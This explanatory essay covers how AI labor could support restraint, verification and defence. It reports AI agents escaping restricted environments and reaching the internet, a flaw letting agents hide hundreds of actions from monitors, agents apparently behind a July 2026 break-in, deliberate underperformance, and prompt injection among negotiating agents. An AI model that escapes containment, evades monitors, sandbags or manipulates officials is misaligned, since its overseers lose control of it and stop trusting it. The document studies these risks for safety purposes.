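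The August pause was partial. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run for longer. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company said it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on August 28, after the company had drawn up new safety and security requirements for it.

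About three weeks later, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting on October 1, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

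In this case, AI labor informed a decision to continue, but outsiders could confirm only part of it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A monitoring gap like this would also undermine a forecast, because if the company's monitors miss an escape, the question resolves as "no" and a forecaster who predicted "no" gets credit for a wrong answer.

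OpenAI said it paused because of incidents and a capability threshold, not a forecast probability. Better forecasting might have given it a credible warning in June, before the July break-in. Since OpenAI was willing to stop after the break-in, such a warning could have led it to isolate its agents better. But it is far from certain that OpenAI would have acted on a probability as readily as on an actual attack.

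In September, the company already knew that its agents could escape, but it misjudged whether its new safeguards would hold. It had hardened and tested its research environments during the August pause, so either those tests missed the configuration error or someone introduced it afterwards. In terms of the worked example, the warning did not sound when it should have. More sensitive tests would have helped more than a greater willingness to pause, although a more cautious company might have waited for stronger evidence before restarting.

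Anthropic's decisions depended more on its willingness to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. The two companies were judging different models and safeguards, so their choices need not reflect different attitudes to risk. But Anthropic had also changed its safety commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had required it to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that a February 2026 update rolled this back. According to Semafor's coverage at the time, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

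Better forecasts of catastrophe would not restore that commitment. The company now gives more weight to the downside of being overtaken, so it will accept more risk before stopping, as in the example where a pause means a loss of 20. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "burning a lead", as the leading company does in Plan C, from "dropping out of the race", where a company stops even if others overtake it. The revised policy seems to allow burning a lead but not dropping out.

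Anthropic has since made one important decision that did rest partly on a forecast. In November, it declared that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, citing its expectations for future models. But it had already weakened the promise under which such a forecast could have led to a pause.

Carlsmith favors "building the brakes", meaning creating the option to stop if stronger evidence of danger appears. He concedes that people are right to be skeptical of a developer that races to the edge of danger and promises to stop at the last second. A published threshold would make such a promise easier to check, because outsiders could see when the forecast had passed it. The developer could still rewrite the threshold, as Anthropic rewrote its policy, but it would have less reason to if its rivals had agreed to stop at the same level.

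## Using AI to slow or steer AI development

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* lists four routes to capability restraint that AI labor could help with: caution by a single developer, coordination among several, enforcement against those who refuse, and changes in wider attitudes and incentives.

### Caution by one developer

A developer can slow down on its own without anyone else's consent. AI can help it by forecasting the risk and giving advice, which Carlsmith hopes could lead managers to make wiser decisions by their own standards. Employees who want to delay a training run may worry about their careers, but an AI system could prepare the best case against every run with little effort. However, the company trains the AI and might, deliberately or not, train it to favor the company's plans.

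A company acting alone can gain only as much time as its lead allows, however good the advice it gets. Its government can help by imposing the same rules on the company's domestic rivals. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this kind of regulation. Each company would submit a safety case to a neutral regulator before taking a dangerous step, and the regulator would keep the company's secrets from its competitors. The regulator would probably have far fewer AI experts than the companies, so it could use AI systems to check the safety cases for gaps. There is no such regulator at the international level.

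### When rivals would rather slow down

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that the danger of extinction can change these incentives. In his example, a country believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose the country values a future it dominates at 1, one that neither side dominates at 0.75, one its rival dominates at 0.5, and extinction at 0. (These values are invented.) If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the country, while holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. If the rival races, racing is still worth 0.5, assuming the country would win, while holding back is worth only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The country therefore does best by matching its rival. Game theorists call this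 a stag hunt, and it is easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma because neither side gains by breaking a joint slowdown.

The difficulty is that the rival might race in secret. If the probability of this is *q*, holding back is worth

0.675(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*

which is more than 0.5 only if *q* is below about 37%. AI could help the two countries find acceptable terms for a slowdown, and it could help them detect secret racing, which would lower *q*.

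### AI negotiators and mediators

An agreement on AI would have many adjustable terms. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, mention which stages of development to regulate, how much hardware to cover, where to put the verification equipment and how long to delay the checks. They think this variety makes it more likely that some combination will suit every country. AI systems could compare thousands of combinations, while diplomats can study only a few at a time.

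An AI mediator could also work with information that the parties won't tell each other. Suppose the United States wants at least 10 inspections a year in each country and China would accept at most 12. A deal is possible, but talks may fail if both sides exaggerate their demands to gain bargaining room. If they tell a mediator their true limits, it can propose 11 without revealing either. A human mediator could do this too, but would remember the limits. The governments could run an AI mediator on a sealed computer and then erase it.

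The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested the "Habermas Machine", a system that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted a statement that it predicted the group would support, the participants criticized the draft, and the system revised it. The study had 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views also tended to converge after the discussion. The researchers replicated the results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

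This is good evidence that AI can find wording that a group of strangers will accept. But the participants did not have to carry out what they endorsed. They also had little reason to lie about their views, while governments negotiating a slowdown would have strong reasons to.

In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 120,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Some agents used prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into a message to take control of the AI system that reads it. This could trick a government's AI agent into revealing how much the government is willing to concede, so diplomats would be safer using AI to prepare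 their positions than letting it negotiate for them.

### Verifying an agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) explains how governments could check AI projects that use thousands of specialized chips for several months. Companies would first confidentially declare which large computing clusters they own and how they use them, including their code, data and models. Inspectors would then have to answer four questions.

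| Question | Ways to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the company do the work it declared? | Rerun random parts of the training on trusted chips and compare the results |
| Did that work follow the rules? | Test the declared models, data and code |
| Did the declared clusters do any other large-scale work? | Compare their power use or network traffic with the declared work |
| Are there undeclared clusters? | Track chips from the factory until their destruction, and use whistleblowers and intelligence agencies |

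A country that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching any of three kinds of violation but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the country will build a hidden cluster, and the whole system is only 30% effective. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions, so one may catch what another misses.

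Governments could introduce whistleblower programs and interviews fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The technical layers need more research before they can resist serious attempts to get around them. Security features inside chips are especially doubtful. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices are easier for both sides to inspect, and engineers could add some of them to existing chips.

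Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about timing. They think separate devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. But they also judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-center computing, and could do so only after several years of serious effort.

AI labor could shorten that effort. Larsen and Greenblatt point out that much of the research can be set up as a contest in which some AI systems try to cheat and others try to catch them, so developers can easily score and train the systems. AI could also compare satellite images, chip sales and electricity records to look for hidden clusters. Human analysts know how to do this, but there are too few to check every large building in a country.

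### An inspector that reports only a verdict

A company's model weights and training code are among its most valuable secrets, so a government might refuse an inspection even if it were following the rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, describes an ideal scheme as one that proves a country is complying while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

To approximate this, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together. Suppose China wants to check an American company's training run. During the run, the company's hardware produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of data, a short string that does not reveal the data but no longer matches if anyone changes the data. The company later sends the encrypted data to the neutral center. Software there checks that the data match the commitments, tests whether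 the run followed the rules, and sends China only the result.

An ordinary program could check whether a company had used more computing power than an agreement allowed. Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to deploy requires more judgment and follow-up questions. Baker and colleagues suggest that people or AI agents could do this testing, but that using people would make it harder to keep the data confidential.

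Carlsmith considers confidentiality one of the main barriers to an agreement under which rivals approve each other's next AI systems. The approving body would need to see how those systems work, and some of its staff might pass the information to their own governments. A government could then use it in a secret AI project, which would shorten the time the agreement gains. An AI inspector could examine the same material, report "pass" or "fail", and keep no memory of what it saw.

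Such a short report can carry very little information. One pass-or-fail verdict a week for ten years comes to about 520 bits, whereas the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits. But even one bit could reveal something valuable, such as whether the company had used a certain training method, so both sides would have to agree in advance on what a "fail" means.

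They would also have to trust several other things:

- The country under inspection has to trust that nothing except the verdict leaves the building, and that the inspector will not invent violations.
- The country asking for the inspection has to trust that the data are genuine and complete, that they contain no hidden instructions meant to manipulate the inspector, and that the model being tested is not deliberately underperforming.
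- Both have to trust the chips in the neutral center and the people who trained the inspector.

Some of these requirements conflict. If China published its test questions, an American company could train its model to pass them, but if China kept them secret, the United States could not be sure that the tests did nothing else. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem, and hope that technical limits on the tests and mutual review of the code could solve it.

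Mutual review works much better for ordinary code than for an AI inspector, because nobody can read a trained model's weights and rule out a secret loyalty. AuditBench's AI auditor often failed to find hidden behaviors even with the best tools. Each government could bring its own inspector, but if the inspectors disagreed, people might have to look at the secret data to find out why. Governments should therefore begin with narrow rules that ordinary programs can check, and use AI inspectors to decide where more testing is needed. Relying on an AI inspector to certify a powerful model as safe would require much more trust.

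### After a suspected breach

Many warnings will be ambiguous. For example, a data center may use more power than expected because of a secret training run or a faulty cooling system. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating, applying more intrusive checks, demanding a temporary shutdown of the cluster and imposing partial penalties. AI could speed up the investigation, which would matter if a violation could produce a dangerous lead within months.

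If the violation is clear, the other countries could stop complying themselves, impose sanctions, cut off exports, or attack the project with cyberweapons or bombs. AI could make some of these responses more effective, but the countries would still have to be willing to use them.

Verification also becomes harder over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post on open research problems in the AI 2040 plan, estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute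 would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

Automated research could also shorten these times. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades, partly because a secret research team is much harder to find than a large data center. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such teams would itself be very frightening.

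AI worsens this dilemma because it could make mass surveillance cheap. The AI Futures Project wants faster work on lie detectors and on AI audits that protect privacy, provided that developers work openly so that no single company or government can capture the technology. Inspectors could use a reliable lie detector to check whether officials know of a secret AI project, but a government could use the same device to find out whom its citizens voted for.

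### Buying time through military and industrial strength

All of these methods except enforcement work best when rivals cooperate. Larsen and Greenblatt's roadmap also considers what a company and its government could do without cooperation. They could use AI labor to speed up industry and develop weapons, such as missiles and drones for attacking data centers, or missile defenses that would weaken an enemy's nuclear deterrent. A country that could stop its rivals' AI projects would have more time to make its own AI safe. Larsen and Greenblatt acknowledge that this strategy is dangerous for the usual reasons, and add that misaligned AI systems might hijack the weapons.

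*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage can restrain AI development on all sides. Part of the argument, as *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) summarizes it, is that other states would find it unacceptable for one state to dominate them with AI or to lose control of it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to disable a project that came close to either outcome, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing its data centers. A state that foresaw this would have less reason to race. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

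Both proposals involve attacks on data centers, but mutual deterrence requires every major power to remain vulnerable to sabotage, while the roadmap's missile defenses would help one side escape retaliation. Carlsmith thinks mutual deterrence looks dangerously unstable, partly because countries might develop good defenses against sabotage. A country that expected to lose its ability to stop a rival might attack while it still could. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one and so encourage rivals to act first.

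AI could also upset nuclear deterrence. Countries hide nuclear weapons in submarines so that no enemy can destroy all of them in a surprise attack. Better undersea sensors could remove that protection, even if the country that developed them only wanted more time for AI safety. Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, imagine that AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the technology would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old pace, and the last of twelve planned American missile submarines would still be waiting for its first deployment.

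The stag-hunt example shows another drawback of this approach. Suppose a military buildup makes a country so afraid of its rival that it values a future under the rival's control at only 0.1, down from 0.5. If it still values a future that neither country dominates halfway between the rival's control and its own, that value falls to 0.55, so a joint slowdown is worth 0.9 × 0.55, or just under 0.5. The country now prefers to race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

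Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, recommend instead that the United States demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they suggest could reduce the risk of a preventive attack. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, wants any government-led AI project to plan how it could use a decisive advantage without using violence, taking away its adversaries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She concedes that this may be impossible, in which case she thinks the project should turn to diplomacy.

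A ban on AI-designed superweapons would not fully solve the problem either. The AI Futures Project notes that a country could gain a military advantage by secretly developing them despite the ban, but that without a ban, countries might enter an arms race that destroys the planet.

Military strength would gain the most time if it were overwhelming and appeared before rivals could respond, but that prospect is also the most likely to make them strike first. Armed forces may not adopt AI that quickly anyway. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. Verification work seems a better use of AI labor for a company with a lead of a few months, because it could help even if rivals learned about it.

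### Is political will the real obstacle?

The remaining route Carlsmith describes is to change people's views and incentives. AI systems could tailor explanations of the risks to individual legislators, translate technical evidence for the public, or build demonstrations of dangerous behavior. People don't have time to do this for every official who needs it. But audiences would have good reason to distrust an AI company that used its own persuasive models to influence the laws that govern it.

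Carlsmith calls widespread political will "the first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint. He adds that large amounts of AI labor may help less with restraint than with alignment research, because restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. Leaders who do not want to slow down will not use better inspection tools. Harack and colleagues accept that without political will, most AI computing will remain impossible to verify.

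What leaders want depends partly on what they can verify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an example at the World Economic Forum, quoted in tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. Amodei wished that AI would take five to ten years to reach a level he expected in one or two. He said that companies could not slow to that pace because adversaries were building the same technology, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach.

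In the stag-hunt example, a leader with this view would accept a slowdown once the probability of secret racing fell below 37%, so better verification could change the decision. But a leader who thought the risk of extinction was negligible would value racing at 1 and a joint slowdown at 0.75, and so would race even if verification were perfect and free.

History partly supports the reply. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. But American and Soviet leaders also wanted a deal by then, so the treaty does not show that verification can create political will.

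On July 28, 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the signatories included leading figures from all the major developers. They asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, which suggests that they saw the lack of tools as part of the problem. As company employees, they cannot commit the United States or China to developing these tools or slowing down.

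Axios and Reuters reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Another exchange was due by November. Talking about incidents does not limit AI development, but it could give officials practice in sharing sensitive information. The talks would also be a natural place to test a small verification project, such as a joint inspection of one data center.

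Political will can also form much faster than technology can be developed. Baker and colleagues note that cooperation followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks, and suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could have a similar effect. If leaders suddenly wanted an agreement, they would have to use whatever verification methods were ready. This is a strong reason to use AI labor to work on verification now, even though most governments have not yet asked for it.

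## Using AI to defend against attacks

Defenses can be improved whatever AI companies decide, while restraint works only if AI developers agree to it or someone can force them to stop. For example, a hospital can repair its software, and a city can test its sewage for new viruses. An AI system that escaped from its developer would need computers to run on, money, and probably people to help it. A person using AI to attack others would face some of the same obstacles. Protecting computers, money, and people better would leave both with fewer options.

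Carlsmith's ideas for using AI labor defensively include better cybersecurity, countermeasures to biological weapons, tools against manipulation, and monitoring for rogue AI systems. In each area, the AI's output protects people only after someone puts it to use, such as by fixing a reported bug or manufacturing a vaccine the AI designed.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. To remove one, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, write a correction (a patch), and install the patch on every computer that runs the software.

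DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether AI could find software flaws and write patches for them without human help. For the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the organizers planted 63 flaws in real software, and seven teams entered automated systems. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them.

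These totals combine the work of all seven teams, so no single system did this well. The organizers also knew where the planted flaws were and could score the patches themselves. Maintainers of ordinary software have to decide whether a report is correct and whether the patch will break something else.

Anthropic began a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox.

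Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone may use and which often depends on volunteers. The table shows the totals Anthropic (2026) published for November 2.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
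| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so many more flaws may still be patched. But the share was also low in May, when they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%.

The security company VulnCheck is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It is unclear why this is so much lower than 629. The ledger gained 15 fixes between September and November, while the models found almost 12,000 more possible flaws.

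A confirmed flaw may also be unimportant. Anthropic counts a flaw as valid even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because it affects code that nobody can normally reach. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details that would let outsiders check its claims.

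The main obstacle is a shortage of people. IT-Administrator's *Daybreak* cites a Linux Foundation and Harvard University study, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects it examined, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of each year's code. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In March 2026 HackerOne paused a program that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software because maintainers could not keep up with the discoveries. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) adds that maintainers also have to sort through plausible reports of flaws that an AI model made up.

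Companies fix flaws faster when they own the code. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. OpenAI reports that its Codex Security tool had examined more than 30 million code changes by June 2026. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. The tool itself classified more than 500,000 others as fixed, which is much weaker evidence than human review.

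AI developers could also help maintainers after a flaw is found. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how a security company used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. OpenAI then spent two months working with the maintainers and several security companies to prepare protections before the flaw became public. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's list will probably get far less human effort.

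### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch does nothing for users who don't install it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call organizations that are slow to install patches "trailing-edge organizations". They rely on old software, have too few security staff, and often expect nobody to bother attacking them. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

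In 2017 the WannaCry attack encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. The same year, the credit-reporting company Equifax patched most of its systems within days of a warning but overlooked one old web application. Attackers got in through it two months later and went unnoticed for 76 days, taking records on about 148 million Americans.

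AI could have kept an inventory of every program Equifax was running and flagged the one staff had missed, but more AI labor would not by itself have made the company's managers act. Years before the attack, an audit had recommended such an inventory, along with automatic patching, and the company had not followed the advice.

Hospitals are particularly slow to patch vulnerabilities. An official at a US health research agency, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, said that health care takes 491 days on average, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Patients are hardly any safer if AI writes a patch in 45 minutes but the hospital still waits months to test and install it.

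AI may help test patches, which is useful because operators of unusual equipment often cannot tell whether a patch will break it. The DARPA competition required systems that could check their own patches, and the agency's program manager told Cybersecurity Dive that infrastructure operators are especially interested in this ability. But adoption has been slow. Theori, which came third in the competition, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical-infrastructure organizations. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits, which came second, has had more success working with the US health department on a project that has fixed many flaws in medical devices.

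AI makes delays in patching more dangerous. When a developer publishes a patch, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version. One security researcher quoted by The Hacker News says AI can turn a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes. If so, even a company that installs every update within two weeks will be exposed for most of that time.

Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make more organizations worth attacking. In a hypothetical example, a criminal could expect to gain $5,000 from a small firm but would need $20,000 of skilled labor to break in. The firm is fairly safe even with poor security. If AI cuts the attacker's costs to $500, the firm becomes a profitable target even though nothing about it has changed.

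### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The offense-defense balance compares how much attackers must invest to succeed with how much defenders must invest to stop them. In a 2019 analysis that Murphy and Stone summarize, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when both sides invest more in finding flaws, attackers tend to benefit at first and defenders later. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but software that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a determined defender may eventually find them all.

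In a simple example, a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders have equally good AI, so each side independently finds a share *x* of them. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers are left with 100*x*(1 − *x*) usable flaws on average. If only half of the fixes reach a given computer, attackers have 100*x*(1 − *x*/2) usable flaws there.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws with all fixes installed | Usable flaws with half the fixes installed |
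|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If all the fixes are installed, better AI on both sides helps defenders once each side finds more than half of the flaws. Even when each side finds 99% of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one flaw remains that attackers can use. If half the fixes are installed, each improvement in both sides' AI makes the computer easier to attack.

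Real software is more complicated, since some flaws are harmless and developers keep adding new ones. But the example suggests that the balance differs between organizations, so the same advance in AI could make Google safer and a small hospital less safe.

Formal verification could remove whole classes of flaws before anyone uses the software. A person specifies something the program must never do, such as reading another program's memory, and an AI system writes a mathematical proof that it never will. A much simpler program then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Carlsmith thinks this could in principle radically improve the world's cybersecurity if AI can verify enough code. Murphy and Stone think it is realistic for some well-equipped companies but far from where most are. Organizations would still have to replace their old software with the verified version.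 Verified software also wouldn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

### A head start for defenders

If AI can help both sides, it makes sense to give it to defenders first. Besides Glasswing, the main program of this kind is OpenAI's Daybreak, which began in May 2026. It offers a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to approved defenders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities. Ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, so the specialized model's main advantage may be that it refuses fewer legitimate requests. In August, OpenAI added a newer model and two levels of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company wants defenders to have these capabilities before attackers use AI on a large scale.

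The benefit of such a program depends on how soon attackers get similar models. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap may be different for hacking skills. Four months would be just enough for a sector that takes 60 to 90 days to patch a flaw, but a hospital that takes 491 days would finish about a year too late.

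Other people are already finding many of the same flaws. VulnCheck counts more than 1,600 duplicates among Anthropic's findings, and a second security company independently found the PHP flaw. Attackers with similar tools could presumably find them too. However, VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks using only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but successful defense would produce the same result, because attackers get little use out of flaws that defenders have already fixed.

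The companies with early access were already among the best defended. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned in a memo quoted in IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) that organizations outside the program would face more patches than their procedures could handle. OpenAI has since offered subsidized access to local governments, infrastructure operators and others, which helps with the price but not with the shortage of staff. DARPA's finalists released their systems as open source. This gives small organizations cheap tools, but attackers can download them too.

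### Biological defense

Chan and colleagues think attack and defense could keep pace in largely digital fields, since both can move at the speed of AI. They add in a note, citing Murphy and Stone, that human organizations may still slow the defenders. Anthropic's patching figures suggest this is already happening. Defenders in biology have the same problem and a harder one, which is that they also need factories, laboratories and nurses.

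Designing a Covid-19 vaccine took little of the time needed to make one available. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but US regulators did not authorize it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. AI might save more time by planning trials or running factories, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether vaccinated people fell ill less often, and health workers would still have to give the injections.

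An attacker also has to do slow physical work before releasing a virus. Murphy and Stone point out that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, whereas a hacker needs only a computer. The asymmetry that Chan and colleagues see between viruses and vaccines is therefore greatest after release, so defenders have good reason to act before then.

One chance to stop a biological attack is when someone orders DNA. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with sequences from known pathogens, and AI could help them recognize dangerous sequences that don't resemble any of these. This protects people only if the company refuses the order and the customer can't buy from another company that doesn't check its orders.

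If an outbreak begins, AI could search genetic data from sewage or hospital samples for an unfamiliar pathogen and warn health officials early. If infections double every three days, a warning 15 days earlier reaches officials when there are one thirty-second as many cases. They still have to confirm the outbreak, persuade a government to act, and find and isolate infected people. A government that waits two weeks for more evidence loses almost all of the advantage.

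Some countermeasures work without anyone identifying the pathogen. Carlsmith mentions protective equipment and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can kill germs in the air of an occupied room. AI could help engineers make these cheaper, and people could put them in place years before an attack. Defenders then wouldn't have to develop these protections while a virus spreads, but somebody would have to pay for equipment that may never be needed.

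The order in which capabilities arrive matters too. Chan and colleagues warn that models with dangerous biological skills could appear before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse. Even a fairly short delay could then be valuable if governments used it to improve screening and build up stockpiles. The case for AI in biological defense depends more on this kind of reasoning than on measured results, whereas cybersecurity at least has counts of patched flaws.

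### Defending people against manipulation

An AI system may not need to break into a computer if it can persuade someone to let it in. It could also talk an official out of investigating it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

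Carlsmith suggests that AI tools could detect and block persuasion techniques meant to manipulate people. This would work only if the tool recognizes the manipulation and the person believes its warning and acts on it. Manipulation is hard to recognize because persuasion is often harmless. An honest charity and a fraudulent one might send the same moving letter, so the tool would have to check who sent it and whether its claims were true.

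AI already seems able to help with checks of this kind. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The attacker had taken over a customer's email account and impersonated someone in phone calls. This is a single success reported by the company that makes the product, with no count of the frauds it missed or the honest transfers it delayed. The case was also relatively easy because the bank had a yes-or-no question to answer, whether the customer had asked for the transfer, and could hold the money while it found out. Nobody could determine as quickly whether an AI adviser had misled a minister about the risks of a new model.

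In a better test of a defensive tool, researchers would give the tool to a random subset of participants, expose everyone to the same manipulative AI, and compare the two groups' decisions. They would have to repeat the test as models improved, because developers could train manipulative systems against the tool.

Organizations can make persuasion less useful. A company can require two people to approve access to its model weights, or make staff confirm unusual requests through a phone number they already have. An AI that is very good at persuading one person would have to persuade two, or get past someone it can't talk to. These rules do not need advanced AI, but AI could look for decisions that still depend on one person.

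An assistant that filters everything people read could influence them more than any outsider could, particularly if many people used the same one. If it were misaligned, it could let its own manipulation through.

### Detecting rogue AI activity

AI companies already use automated monitors on their own agents. Somebody also has to notice when an AI system acts outside its developer's control. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that this can take days even when the developer is still running the agents. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

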